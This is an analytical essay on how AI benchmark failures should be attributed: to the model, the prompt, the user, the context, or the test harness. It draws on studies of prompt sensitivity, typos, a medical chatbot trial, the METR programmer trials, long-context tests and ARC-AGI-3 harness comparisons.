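Longmire describes four stages in the definition of AGI. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level intelligence across cognitive domains, with the Turing test as the benchmark. When language models passed informal versions of the test, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on capabilities. Longmire counts that change as progressive because it came with a prediction that benchmark scores would improve. He thinks the later changes only accommodated failures. In the third stage, researchers replaced benchmarks that models had mastered, and OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the fourth, Chen and his co-authors declared in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, and the investment firm Sequoia defined it as "the ability to figure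 things out". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar charge about the *Nature* article, but Longmire says that the definition shrank at each stage in response to a particular failure.

The history does not fit this pattern well. OpenAI had already used its definition in its 2018 charter, so the definition cannot have been a response to disappointments in 2024. ARC-AGI-2, which Longmire includes in the third stage, made the test harder rather than shrinking the requirements. *Summits and Goalposts* compares the bad kind of goalpost-moving to the epicycles (small extra circles) that ancient astronomers added to planets' orbits to fit observations they already had, but it treats the ARC-AGI series as an example of a progressive programme. It and Longmire apply the same test to the same benchmark and reach opposite verdicts.

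They can do so partly because Longmire groups together people who never shared a theory. Lakatos's test applies to how the supporters of a hard core respond when evidence counts against it. The designers of ARC-AGI, an investment firm and four academics writing in *Nature* are not revising one another's theory, so a difference between their definitions is not necessarily a retreat by any of them.

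Another, simpler explanation for the confusion is that uneven progress exposed an old disagreement about what AGI means. The policy researcher Helen Toner says in *The term AGI is almost useless* that people's definitions tend to differ a lot in the details, including whether AI must match or exceed humans and on which tasks. It once seemed possible that these differences would not matter much in practice, because a system that improved smoothly might meet all the definitions at about the same time. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly observes that people often use overlapping evidence to argue that AGI has arrived and that it is decades away, because the term has no single, stable meaning. Longmire may be right that some people weakened their definitions, but to show it he would need to compare what the same people said before and after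 a failure.

### The ARC-AGI-2 scores

In his own theory, Longmire distinguishes "derivation", which transforms inputs according to learned patterns, from "origination", which reaches something new through contact with the world. He holds that general intelligence requires origination, that current AI systems are capable only of derivation, and that making them larger will not change this. He draws five predictions from this theory and marks all five as corroborated. One is that systems that imitate behaviour will level off below real generalisation on unfamiliar tasks. His evidence for this prediction is that scores fell from 85% on ARC-AGI-1 to about 1% on ARC-AGI-2.

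Longmire's figure of 1% was already old when he posted it. He describes the ARC-AGI-2 results as discouraging "as of early 2026", and he cites the *Nature* article that Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, was still calling "recent" on 9 February 2026. But ARC-AGI-2 came out in early 2025, and scores near 1% date from its first months. By 22 April 2025, ARC Prize had scored OpenAI's o3 at 2.9% on its medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that gives the average human score as 60%. *Summits and Goalposts* reports that the leading models took about a year to approach human level. It gives neither the scores nor the month, so the size of the error is uncertain, but 1% was almost certainly far too low by the time Longmire posted.

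Even in April 2025, the scores did not cleanly measure what the models could do, because the high-compute versions of o3 and o4-mini failed to respond or ran out of time on most of the tasks. A model that does not finish has failed the test as a product, but this is weak evidence that it could not have solved the puzzles with more time. Blaming something other than the model is reasonable in such a case, and someone could have tested that explanation by extending the time limit.

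The later scores remove Longmire's evidence for a plateau. They do not show that AGI has arrived. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points out that ARC-AGI-2 was never meant to test for that. The scores also do not refute his distinction between origination and derivation. He could argue that developers trained the models on similar puzzles, so the tasks were no longer unfamiliar. That may be true, but it needs evidence, such as a drop in scores on new puzzles that people find equally easy. ARC-AGI-3 offered something close to this, but scores on it also rose from near zero within months. A plateau is a claim about how scores change over time, so a low score in a benchmark's first months is poor evidence for one.

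### What Longmire said would change his mind

Longmire lists three results that would falsify or significantly weaken his theory, and gives a probability for each. He gives a 10% chance that, within five years, a system limited to derivation will pass a suite of novelty tests while also revising its own model of the world from new input and producing more diverse outputs as tasks become less familiar. He gives a 5% chance that larger models alone will bring the failure rate of companies' AI projects, which he reports as 70% to 95%, below about 30%. He gives a 15% chance that studies of creativity will find genuinely diverse outputs from language models at scale. Few people who argue about AGI commit themselves this far, and he criticises other sceptics for not saying what would count against their views.

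But he required more of evidence against his theory than of evidence for it. He counted a low score on ARC-AGI-2 by itself as support, but high scores on tests of novelty would count against him only if the system also revised its model of the world and produced more diverse outputs. As with the Turing test, if a low score raises the probability of his theory, a high score by itself has to lower it, at least a little.

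The condition about companies has a different problem, which is that companies will hardly ever meet it. He would accept an improvement as evidence only if it came from larger models, "without changes in deployment methodology". Companies change their harnesses, training and working practices all the time, so he could attribute almost any improvement to one of those changes, just as defenders attribute failures to the harness. He may be right to want the effect of larger models separated from the effect of other changes, but this condition is unlikely to ever prove his theory wrong.

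His five corroborated predictions are also weaker than they look. Lakatos wanted predictions of facts that nobody yet expected. The earliest of his own papers that Longmire lists is from 2025. His sources include a 2024 study of failed company projects by the research organisation RAND, and 2024 papers on the inevitability of false statements and the diversity of AI-generated research ideas. A theory deserves some credit for fitting known results, but by the standard he applies to the AGI programme, fitting them afterwards is a sign of a degenerating programme.

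His forecasts are more useful, though some are hard to score. He gave a 20% to 25% chance that AI agents working within a harness would produce "a genuine surprise" within two years. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 might qualify. But he also wrote that the programme would recover if agents achieved stable autonomy over long tasks, and solving a set of puzzles does not show that. Because he did not name a test or a score, he and a defender of AI could honestly read the same result differently.

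Longmire could have avoided this by predicting, for example, that no language model would score above 30% on ARC-AGI-2 before 2028 in any harness that ARC Prize accepts. That forecast specifies the test, the threshold, the date and who decides whether the harness was fair. If models approached the human average in about a year, as *Summits and Goalposts* reports, the forecast would already have failed, and he would have had to say which part of his theory was responsible.

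## When is a failure due to the prompt, the user or the context?

When a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the failure may still be due to the model, because a prompt can trigger a failure that a limitation in the model makes possible. If a bridge rated for 20 tonnes collapses under a 10-tonne lorry, the lorry triggered the collapse, but the weakness was in the bridge. If the lorry had weighed 40 tonnes, the driver would have been at fault.

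If a failure disappears when someone changes the prompt, the user or the context, the part they changed triggered it. Deciding which part was inadequate also requires a standard for what the model should have been able to handle, like a bridge's load rating. Sometimes the standard is obvious, such as the input length that a developer advertises. In other cases, such as a vague question from someone who feels ill, people can reasonably disagree about what the standard should be.

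### Changes of format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements of prompt sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it, or whether answer options had letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten equivalent formats at random and compared the best score with the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

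Prompt wording also affected scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. If some formats were simply confusing, they should have lowered most models' scores. The weak agreement between models suggests that the format triggered the problem, but that the problem was in how each model handled it.

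Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity came from the grading method. Researchers had often scored multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability, without reading a reply, or had accepted a reply only if it matched a fixed pattern. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under the probability method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma-2's replies and compared them with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human annotators mostly agreed with the grading model.

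Sclar and colleagues scored models in the same two ways, so grading may also account for some of the 76-point difference they found, although nobody has shown how much. Neither scoring method is always fairer to the model. Hu and Frank found the opposite problem in small base models, which did better when researchers measured their probabilities than when the models had to answer a question.

A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had annotators check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were marked the same way, right or wrong, under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% were. The models always gave their most probable reply, so the changes were due to the templates rather than chance. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

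A defender might take an answer that is right under one template and wrong under another as evidence that the model knew it all along. But a model that is unsure will also switch between answers when someone changes the wording. If it guesses independently among four options under each of 12 templates, the chance that it is right at least once is

1 − (3/4)<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.97

In that case the wording triggers the wrong answer, but the model is limited because it does not know the right one.

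### Has the sensitivity shrunk?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The four kinds of change were word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many points a model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

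| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a loss of up to about 21%, but in these results only the smallest Llama model lost that much, and only from padding. Neither commercial model lost 10 points or more from any kind of change.

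Models have probably become less sensitive to prompt format. Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats for GPT-3.5, while Romanou and colleagues found a gap of 1.6 points between the best and worst kinds of padding for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and format changes. But GPT-5 lost about as many points from damaged words as an open model with 8 billion parameters did.

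Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the prompt. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They split its variance into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*<sub>item</sub> + *V*<sub>prompt</sub>

The first part reflects questions that a model gets consistently right or wrong, and the second reflects questions it gets right in some versions and wrong in others. The prompt's share was more than a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance. A high share also doesn't mean that a model fails often. A model that answered every question correctly in 98% of its versions would have a prompt share of 100%.

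A single change reportedly altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these cases may reflect only small changes in score, since a ranking changes whenever two models with nearly equal scores swap places.

There is some evidence that rewording a question has little effect on models' choices, as well as on their accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a test in which models chose which of two things to deal with first, such as a watercolour or a healthy dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain on both. Rewording 262 such questions did not reliably shift the choices of four models.

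### Typing errors

Typing errors caused the largest losses on a recent commercial model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter in 10% of the words with a character from a neighbouring key. GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended thinking, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. They tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the evidence that typos lowered the score is stronger than the evidence that extended thinking made the drop larger.

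Romanou and colleagues found that more computation before answering, the usual remedy for wrong answers, helped only slightly. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, word-level changes lowered its score by 2.4 points instead of 2.8.

Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the tokenizer. It splits a misspelt word into unusual tokens because the word no longer matches the chunks of text the network learned from, and these tokens draw a disproportionate share of the network's attention. To test this, they replaced the internal representations of damaged tokens in a small Llama model with nearby undamaged ones. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the clean questions. Reducing the network's attention to the damaged tokens lowered accuracy, apparently because the network was using them to work out the intended word.

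One of their controls supports this account only weakly. They compared questions with typos to questions of about the same length that contained harmless extra words. The small Llama model scored 66.2% with the extra words, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. With 500 questions in each group, those differences are too small to show that the typos did more harm than the length.

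Some of the changes also altered the meaning of the prompt. Damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on the maths problems. If swapping two characters turns 48 into 84, a model may work out the new sum correctly and still be marked wrong. Unlike most damaged words, a damaged number usually can't be recovered from the rest of the sentence. In such cases the prompt contains a false fact, so the failure is weak evidence about the model.

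### Is failing under a harmless rewording a limitation of the model?

If a model succeeds with one prompt and fails with another that contains the same information and asks for the same thing, the task can't explain the difference. Once a tester has ruled out chance and grading errors, the difference must come from how the model processes the text. The failure is evidence of a limitation in the model, even if the user could have avoided it by typing more carefully.

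Whether this limitation counts against a claim depends on what the claim was. If a model gets an arithmetic question wrong because of typos, that counts against the claim that a chatbot reliably answers ordinary people's arithmetic questions, since ordinary people make typos. It does not refute the claim that the model can do arithmetic. A defender who retreats to that claim is moving the goalposts only if the original claim was about ordinary people.

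A defender can also reply that people misread badly written questions too, and that it is unfair to expect more of a machine. This seems right when the question is ambiguous or leaves something out. A useful standard is whether a careful person would understand both versions of a question the same way. By this standard, GPT-5's 5.7-point loss on paraphrased questions looks like a limitation of the model, provided the paraphrases kept the meaning. The car-wash question is a less clear case, since more than a quarter of people also got it wrong.

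### People asking chatbots about symptoms

Besides wording the question, a user decides what to mention, whether to correct a misunderstanding, and what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance is lost in this process, using a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK.

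Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, chose one of five courses of action from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. Four other doctors wrote the lists of relevant conditions.

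When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

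The conversations show where the relevant conditions were lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Somewhere in a conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| In the participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points, occurred before participants had to judge the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues think participants had not given the models the necessary information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of what the model needed, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. If a chatbot gives an opinion without asking, the missing information is the trigger, and the chatbot's failure to ask is a limitation. The trial did not compare different instructions, so the limitation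 could be in the model or in its instructions.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Unless the small differences between the messages mattered medically, that inconsistency was the model's fault.

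The second drop, from about 69% to below 34.5%, looks more like a failure by the users, since the right answer was on their screens. But the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and someone without medical training has little basis for choosing among them. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions each. Picking that many suggestions at random would have put a relevant one in roughly 41% of their answers, so much of this drop could come from writing shorter lists.

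Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that had the scenario and played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people but far less often than the models alone (94.9%). So information seems to get lost in the conversation even when no human takes part, though the simulated patients may also have left out symptoms.

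The trial is strong evidence against the claim that these chatbots helped the public judge their symptoms, and good evidence that the models had most of the medical knowledge needed to name a condition. They were much worse at recommending a course of action, which was partly the models' failure because they were wrong in almost half the cases even with the full scenario.

The University of Oxford's publicity for the trial, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), attributed the risks to the chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", whereas the paper identified the interaction with users as the main challenge. Both descriptions are partly true, but defenders and critics of the chatbots could each quote the one that suits them.

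The participants were acting out written scenarios and were not actually ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial with people who were very good at their work, unlike the participants in the Oxford trial, who had little reason to be good at their task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on mature open-source projects they already knew. The programmers specified each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI for it. According to Domenic, one of the participants,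 there were 246 tasks.

Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they thought that AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

The trial measured how long a person took with a set of tools, though critics of AI often cite it as evidence that the models were bad at programming. A tool can slow someone down without giving a wrong answer, if explaining the task, waiting and checking the code take longer than writing it by hand. The trial shows that these programmers were slower on these tasks with these tools, but not whether the model, the harness, the users or the projects were responsible.

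A defender of the tools could object that the programmers lacked practice with them, which would make the failure the users' fault. Random assignment made the tasks with and without AI comparable, but it doesn't answer this objection, because the same person, with the same lack of practice, would have done both. One could test the objection by giving the same tools to programmers with different amounts of practice.

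METR (2026) described a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. The change among the original programmers is what we would expect if the objection were right, but the tools had also improved, so the follow-up cannot separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

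METR considers even these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, since the missing tasks and people are likely to be those that AI helps most.

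People have both overstated and understated the follow-up's findings. Bowley describes posts that presented it as proof of an 18% increase in productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds a 20% speed-up, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up and does not offer 20% as a best guess. It seems likely that AI helped these programmers more at the end of 2025 than at the start, but nobody knows by how much or why.

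### Missing, wrong and excessive information

The table sorts problems with the context by what information the model was given, and shows a plausible division of responsibility for each case.

| What was in the context | Trigger | Limited part |
|---|---|---|
| The needed fact was absent, and the model could not infer it or look it up | Missing fact | The person or software that should have supplied it |
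| A false fact, with nothing to contradict it | Wrong fact | The source of the false fact |
| The right fact, with similar but irrelevant ones | Distraction | The model, if a careful reader could tell them apart |
| The right fact among a lot of other text, within the advertised length | Length | The model |
| More text than the model can take in | Length | The person or software that sent it |

The Oxford trial illustrates a complication in the first case. A model that lacks a fact cannot be expected to give the right answer, but it can ask for the fact or say that it is missing. If it answers confidently instead, the missing fact is one failure and the confident answer is another, and supplying the fact would hide the second.

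It is also risky to conclude from a model's answer alone that the context lacked a fact, because the model may have overlooked it. In tests by the company Chroma, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It replied that the dates were not in the chat history, but both were there.

### Long inputs

That example comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which describes tests of 18 models in July 2025. Chroma's business is retrieval, which means finding relevant text to give to a model, so it benefits if people believe that models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, and its main experiment was well designed to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

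In that experiment, Chroma hid a sentence in a long text and asked models a question about it. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had got from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma kept the question and the sentence the same but added more irrelevant text. Performance fell as the input got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. The better models had found even the dissimilar sentences in short inputs, so neither the question nor the sentence was too hard for them. The sentence's position in the text made no notable difference.

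Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences easily confused with the right one, such as advice from a college professor instead of a classmate. A single distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it more than others, and these differences grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to decline to answer when they were uncertain, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A careful reader with enough time could distinguish a professor from a classmate, so these errors seem to come from limitations of the models.

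The most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Chroma gave each model either the full history, of about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, of about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Extended thinking improved scores on both versions, but scores on the short version were still higher. The full history filled only about a ninth of GPT-4.1's advertised context window of a million tokens.

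The short version was also easier because someone had already picked out the relevant parts. A model that succeeds with 300 tokens but fails with 113,000 can reason from the facts once it has them, but cannot reliably find and use them by itself. Both abilities belong to the model, so the model is still the limited part. But this test cannot show whether the model failed to find the facts or failed to reason about them among so much other text. The hidden-sentence experiment is better evidence that length alone hurts performance.

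Chroma also reports two results whose causes it does not claim to know. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, although most people would presumably find shuffled text harder to read. The models also made errors when they only had to copy a long series of repeated words with one different word in it.

Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model can encode the information it needs from a long input and still fail to state it in its answer. If so, the context did supply the information, and it would be wrong to blame the failure on its absence. However, detecting information in a model's internal activity does not show that the model was able to use it. The finding is consistent with both a hidden ability and a missing connection between what the model encodes and what it writes.

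Advocates of "context engineering" are right that removing irrelevant text can fix a failure, so the context is a good place to make the repair. But if a model can answer only after someone cuts 113,000 tokens down to 300, the limitation is in the model, and the better-chosen context works around it.

Chroma tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may handle long inputs better. Its tests are published, so anyone can run them on a newer model. The hidden-sentence test is the most informative because it varies only the amount of irrelevant text.

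## How much of a result belongs to the harness?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Depending on which score they saw, readers might conclude that the model had a serious weakness in learning unfamiliar games or that it had none.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Some have found that changing it moves scores much more than changing the model does, while others have found differences of only a few points between harnesses. They compared different models, harnesses and tasks, which explains much of the disagreement.

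### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when the conversation gets long, it summarises the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

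ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort levels. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points rather than 37. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Adapter, partly because Adapter scores were already close to 100% and had little room to rise. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. It is unclear why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness.

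The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning this. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, also gives 99.9% as the model's score.

The fair comparison with earlier models is 62.7% against 7.8%, because both scores come from the Standard harness. The improvement is still very large, and it was fast. On 30 June the best verified score was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*. ARC Prize now reports both Standard and Adapter scores. It recommends the Standard harness for comparing models and uses the Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

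OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

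OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and it used the result to recommend its own programming interface. But it changed only how the harness handled the model's history, which is a sound way to test whether the harness was lowering the model's score. The harness explained much of Sol's low score but not all, since 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. By the rule of symmetry, anyone who blames the Standard harness for Sol's 7.8% must also credit the Adapter with some of Astra's 99.9%.

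The Adapter carries forward the model's own reasoning and does not seem to supply answers, although ARC Prize cannot check this because it cannot see the reasoning. The Adapter may also be the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people, who remember why they made their last move. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chose to keep.

Results are harder to interpret when the harness includes tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

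Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If that is right, Opus 5 gained more from the change of harness than Astra gained over Sol in the Standard harness. This is one of the largest effects reported on this test, but also the least certain, because Strands makes the harness it was testing and its score is not a verified ARC Prize result. If the company used the public games, it could also have tuned the harness to them.

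### Harnesses and API providers

The harness can have a large effect on scores in programming as well as in puzzle games. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, graded automatically by running tests on the finished code. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It also reports that harnesses have an especially large effect on weaker models.

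Prompts mattered much less on simple questions. When the open model gpt-oss answered the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (settings for how random the output is), its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much.

They also found that some failures come from the API provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. Many testers reach models through a provider, which is part of neither the model nor, strictly, the harness. Several open models were given the same science questions through different providers, and every model's score, averaged over four runs, depended on the provider. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty replies or cut answers off below the advertised length. When requests went to Amazon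 Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for reasoning effort never arrived, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A tester who did not know this could easily have concluded that more reasoning does not help.

In this experiment, a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before it publishes a score, so the gaps between providers are larger than careful testing would show. But not every tester is so careful, and the providers did noticeably worse with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with an established one. Testers are therefore most likely to underrate an open model when it is new.

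The post calls the harness the biggest influence on results in one place and the provider the biggest in another. The first claim is about agents that work in many steps, and the second is mainly about open models. Harness and provider were not varied together, so the results cannot show which matters more.

### Three models in three harnesses

To find out whether the model or the harness matters more, researchers have to vary both. A locked-harness test runs every model in the same harness, so it shows which model does best there but not whether the ranking would hold in other harnesses. A crossed design runs every model in each of several harnesses.

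In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each of three models with each of three harnesses. They argue that on long tasks, when models are of similar ability, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does. They reason that a model receives only what the harness puts in its context, so it can't use an earlier step that the harness hasn't kept or respond to an error that the harness hides.

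Before running their own experiment, they looked at published results. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. They also list Viv Trivedy's report of a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the model unchanged. This appears to be the result that Osmani described only as a climb from the top 30 to the top 5. But different teams built the public harnesses with different budgets, so these results do not show which features of a harness made the difference.

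For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 100 SWE-bench Verified problems and limited each attempt to 50 steps. The minimal harness kept the full history, showed raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, explained errors more clearly and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked the work at each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. They ran each combination twice and averaged the scores. The last row and column show variances, in squared percentage points.

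| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Let *B*(*m*, *h*) be the score of model *m* in harness *h*. Harness variance measures how far a model's scores spread across harnesses, and model variance measures how far the scores in one harness spread across models:

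HV(*m*) = Var<sub>h</sub>[*B*(*m*, *h*)]

MV(*h*) = Var<sub>m</sub>[*B*(*m*, *h*)]

For GLM-5.1, the mean score is 58.2%. Its three scores differ from that by −5.7, −1.7 and 7.3 points, and the average of the squared differences is 29.56. In the minimal harness, the three models' mean is 53.2%, and the same calculation gives a model variance of 1.72. Averaged over the models, the harness variance is 18.48. Averaged over the harnesses, the model variance is 2.37. The ratio between them is

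18.48 / 2.37 ≈ 7.8

Because variances are squared, a variance ratio of 7.8 means that scores typically varied about 2.8 times (the square root of 7.8) as much across harnesses as across models, not 7.8 times. The standard deviation was about 4.3 points across harnesses and 1.5 points across models.

Zhang and colleagues also counted ranking reversals, in which two models change places when the harness changes. They found reversals in six of the nine comparisons that three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses allow. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness but lost to it by 2 points in the full one. Each of the three models came first in one harness.

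Their logs show why the harness probably helped. With the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings, or broke something that had worked. Checks in the full harness caught many incomplete fixes and ineffective tests before the model submitted its work. These failures went away without any change to the models' weights, so it would have been wrong to attribute them all to a lack of programming ability.

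### How far to trust the ratio

Zhang and colleagues were likely to find much more variance between harnesses than between models, because they chose models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and harnesses that ranged from very basic to elaborate. They acknowledged this, limited their claim to models of similar ability, and said that the ratio between the two variances is not universal.

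The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would raise the average model variance from 2.37 to about 77, while hardly changing the average harness variance. The ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.23, so the same harnesses would seem much less important than the choice of model. The choice of harnesses also affects the ratio, though less: leaving out the minimal harness reduces it from 7.8 to about 3.3.

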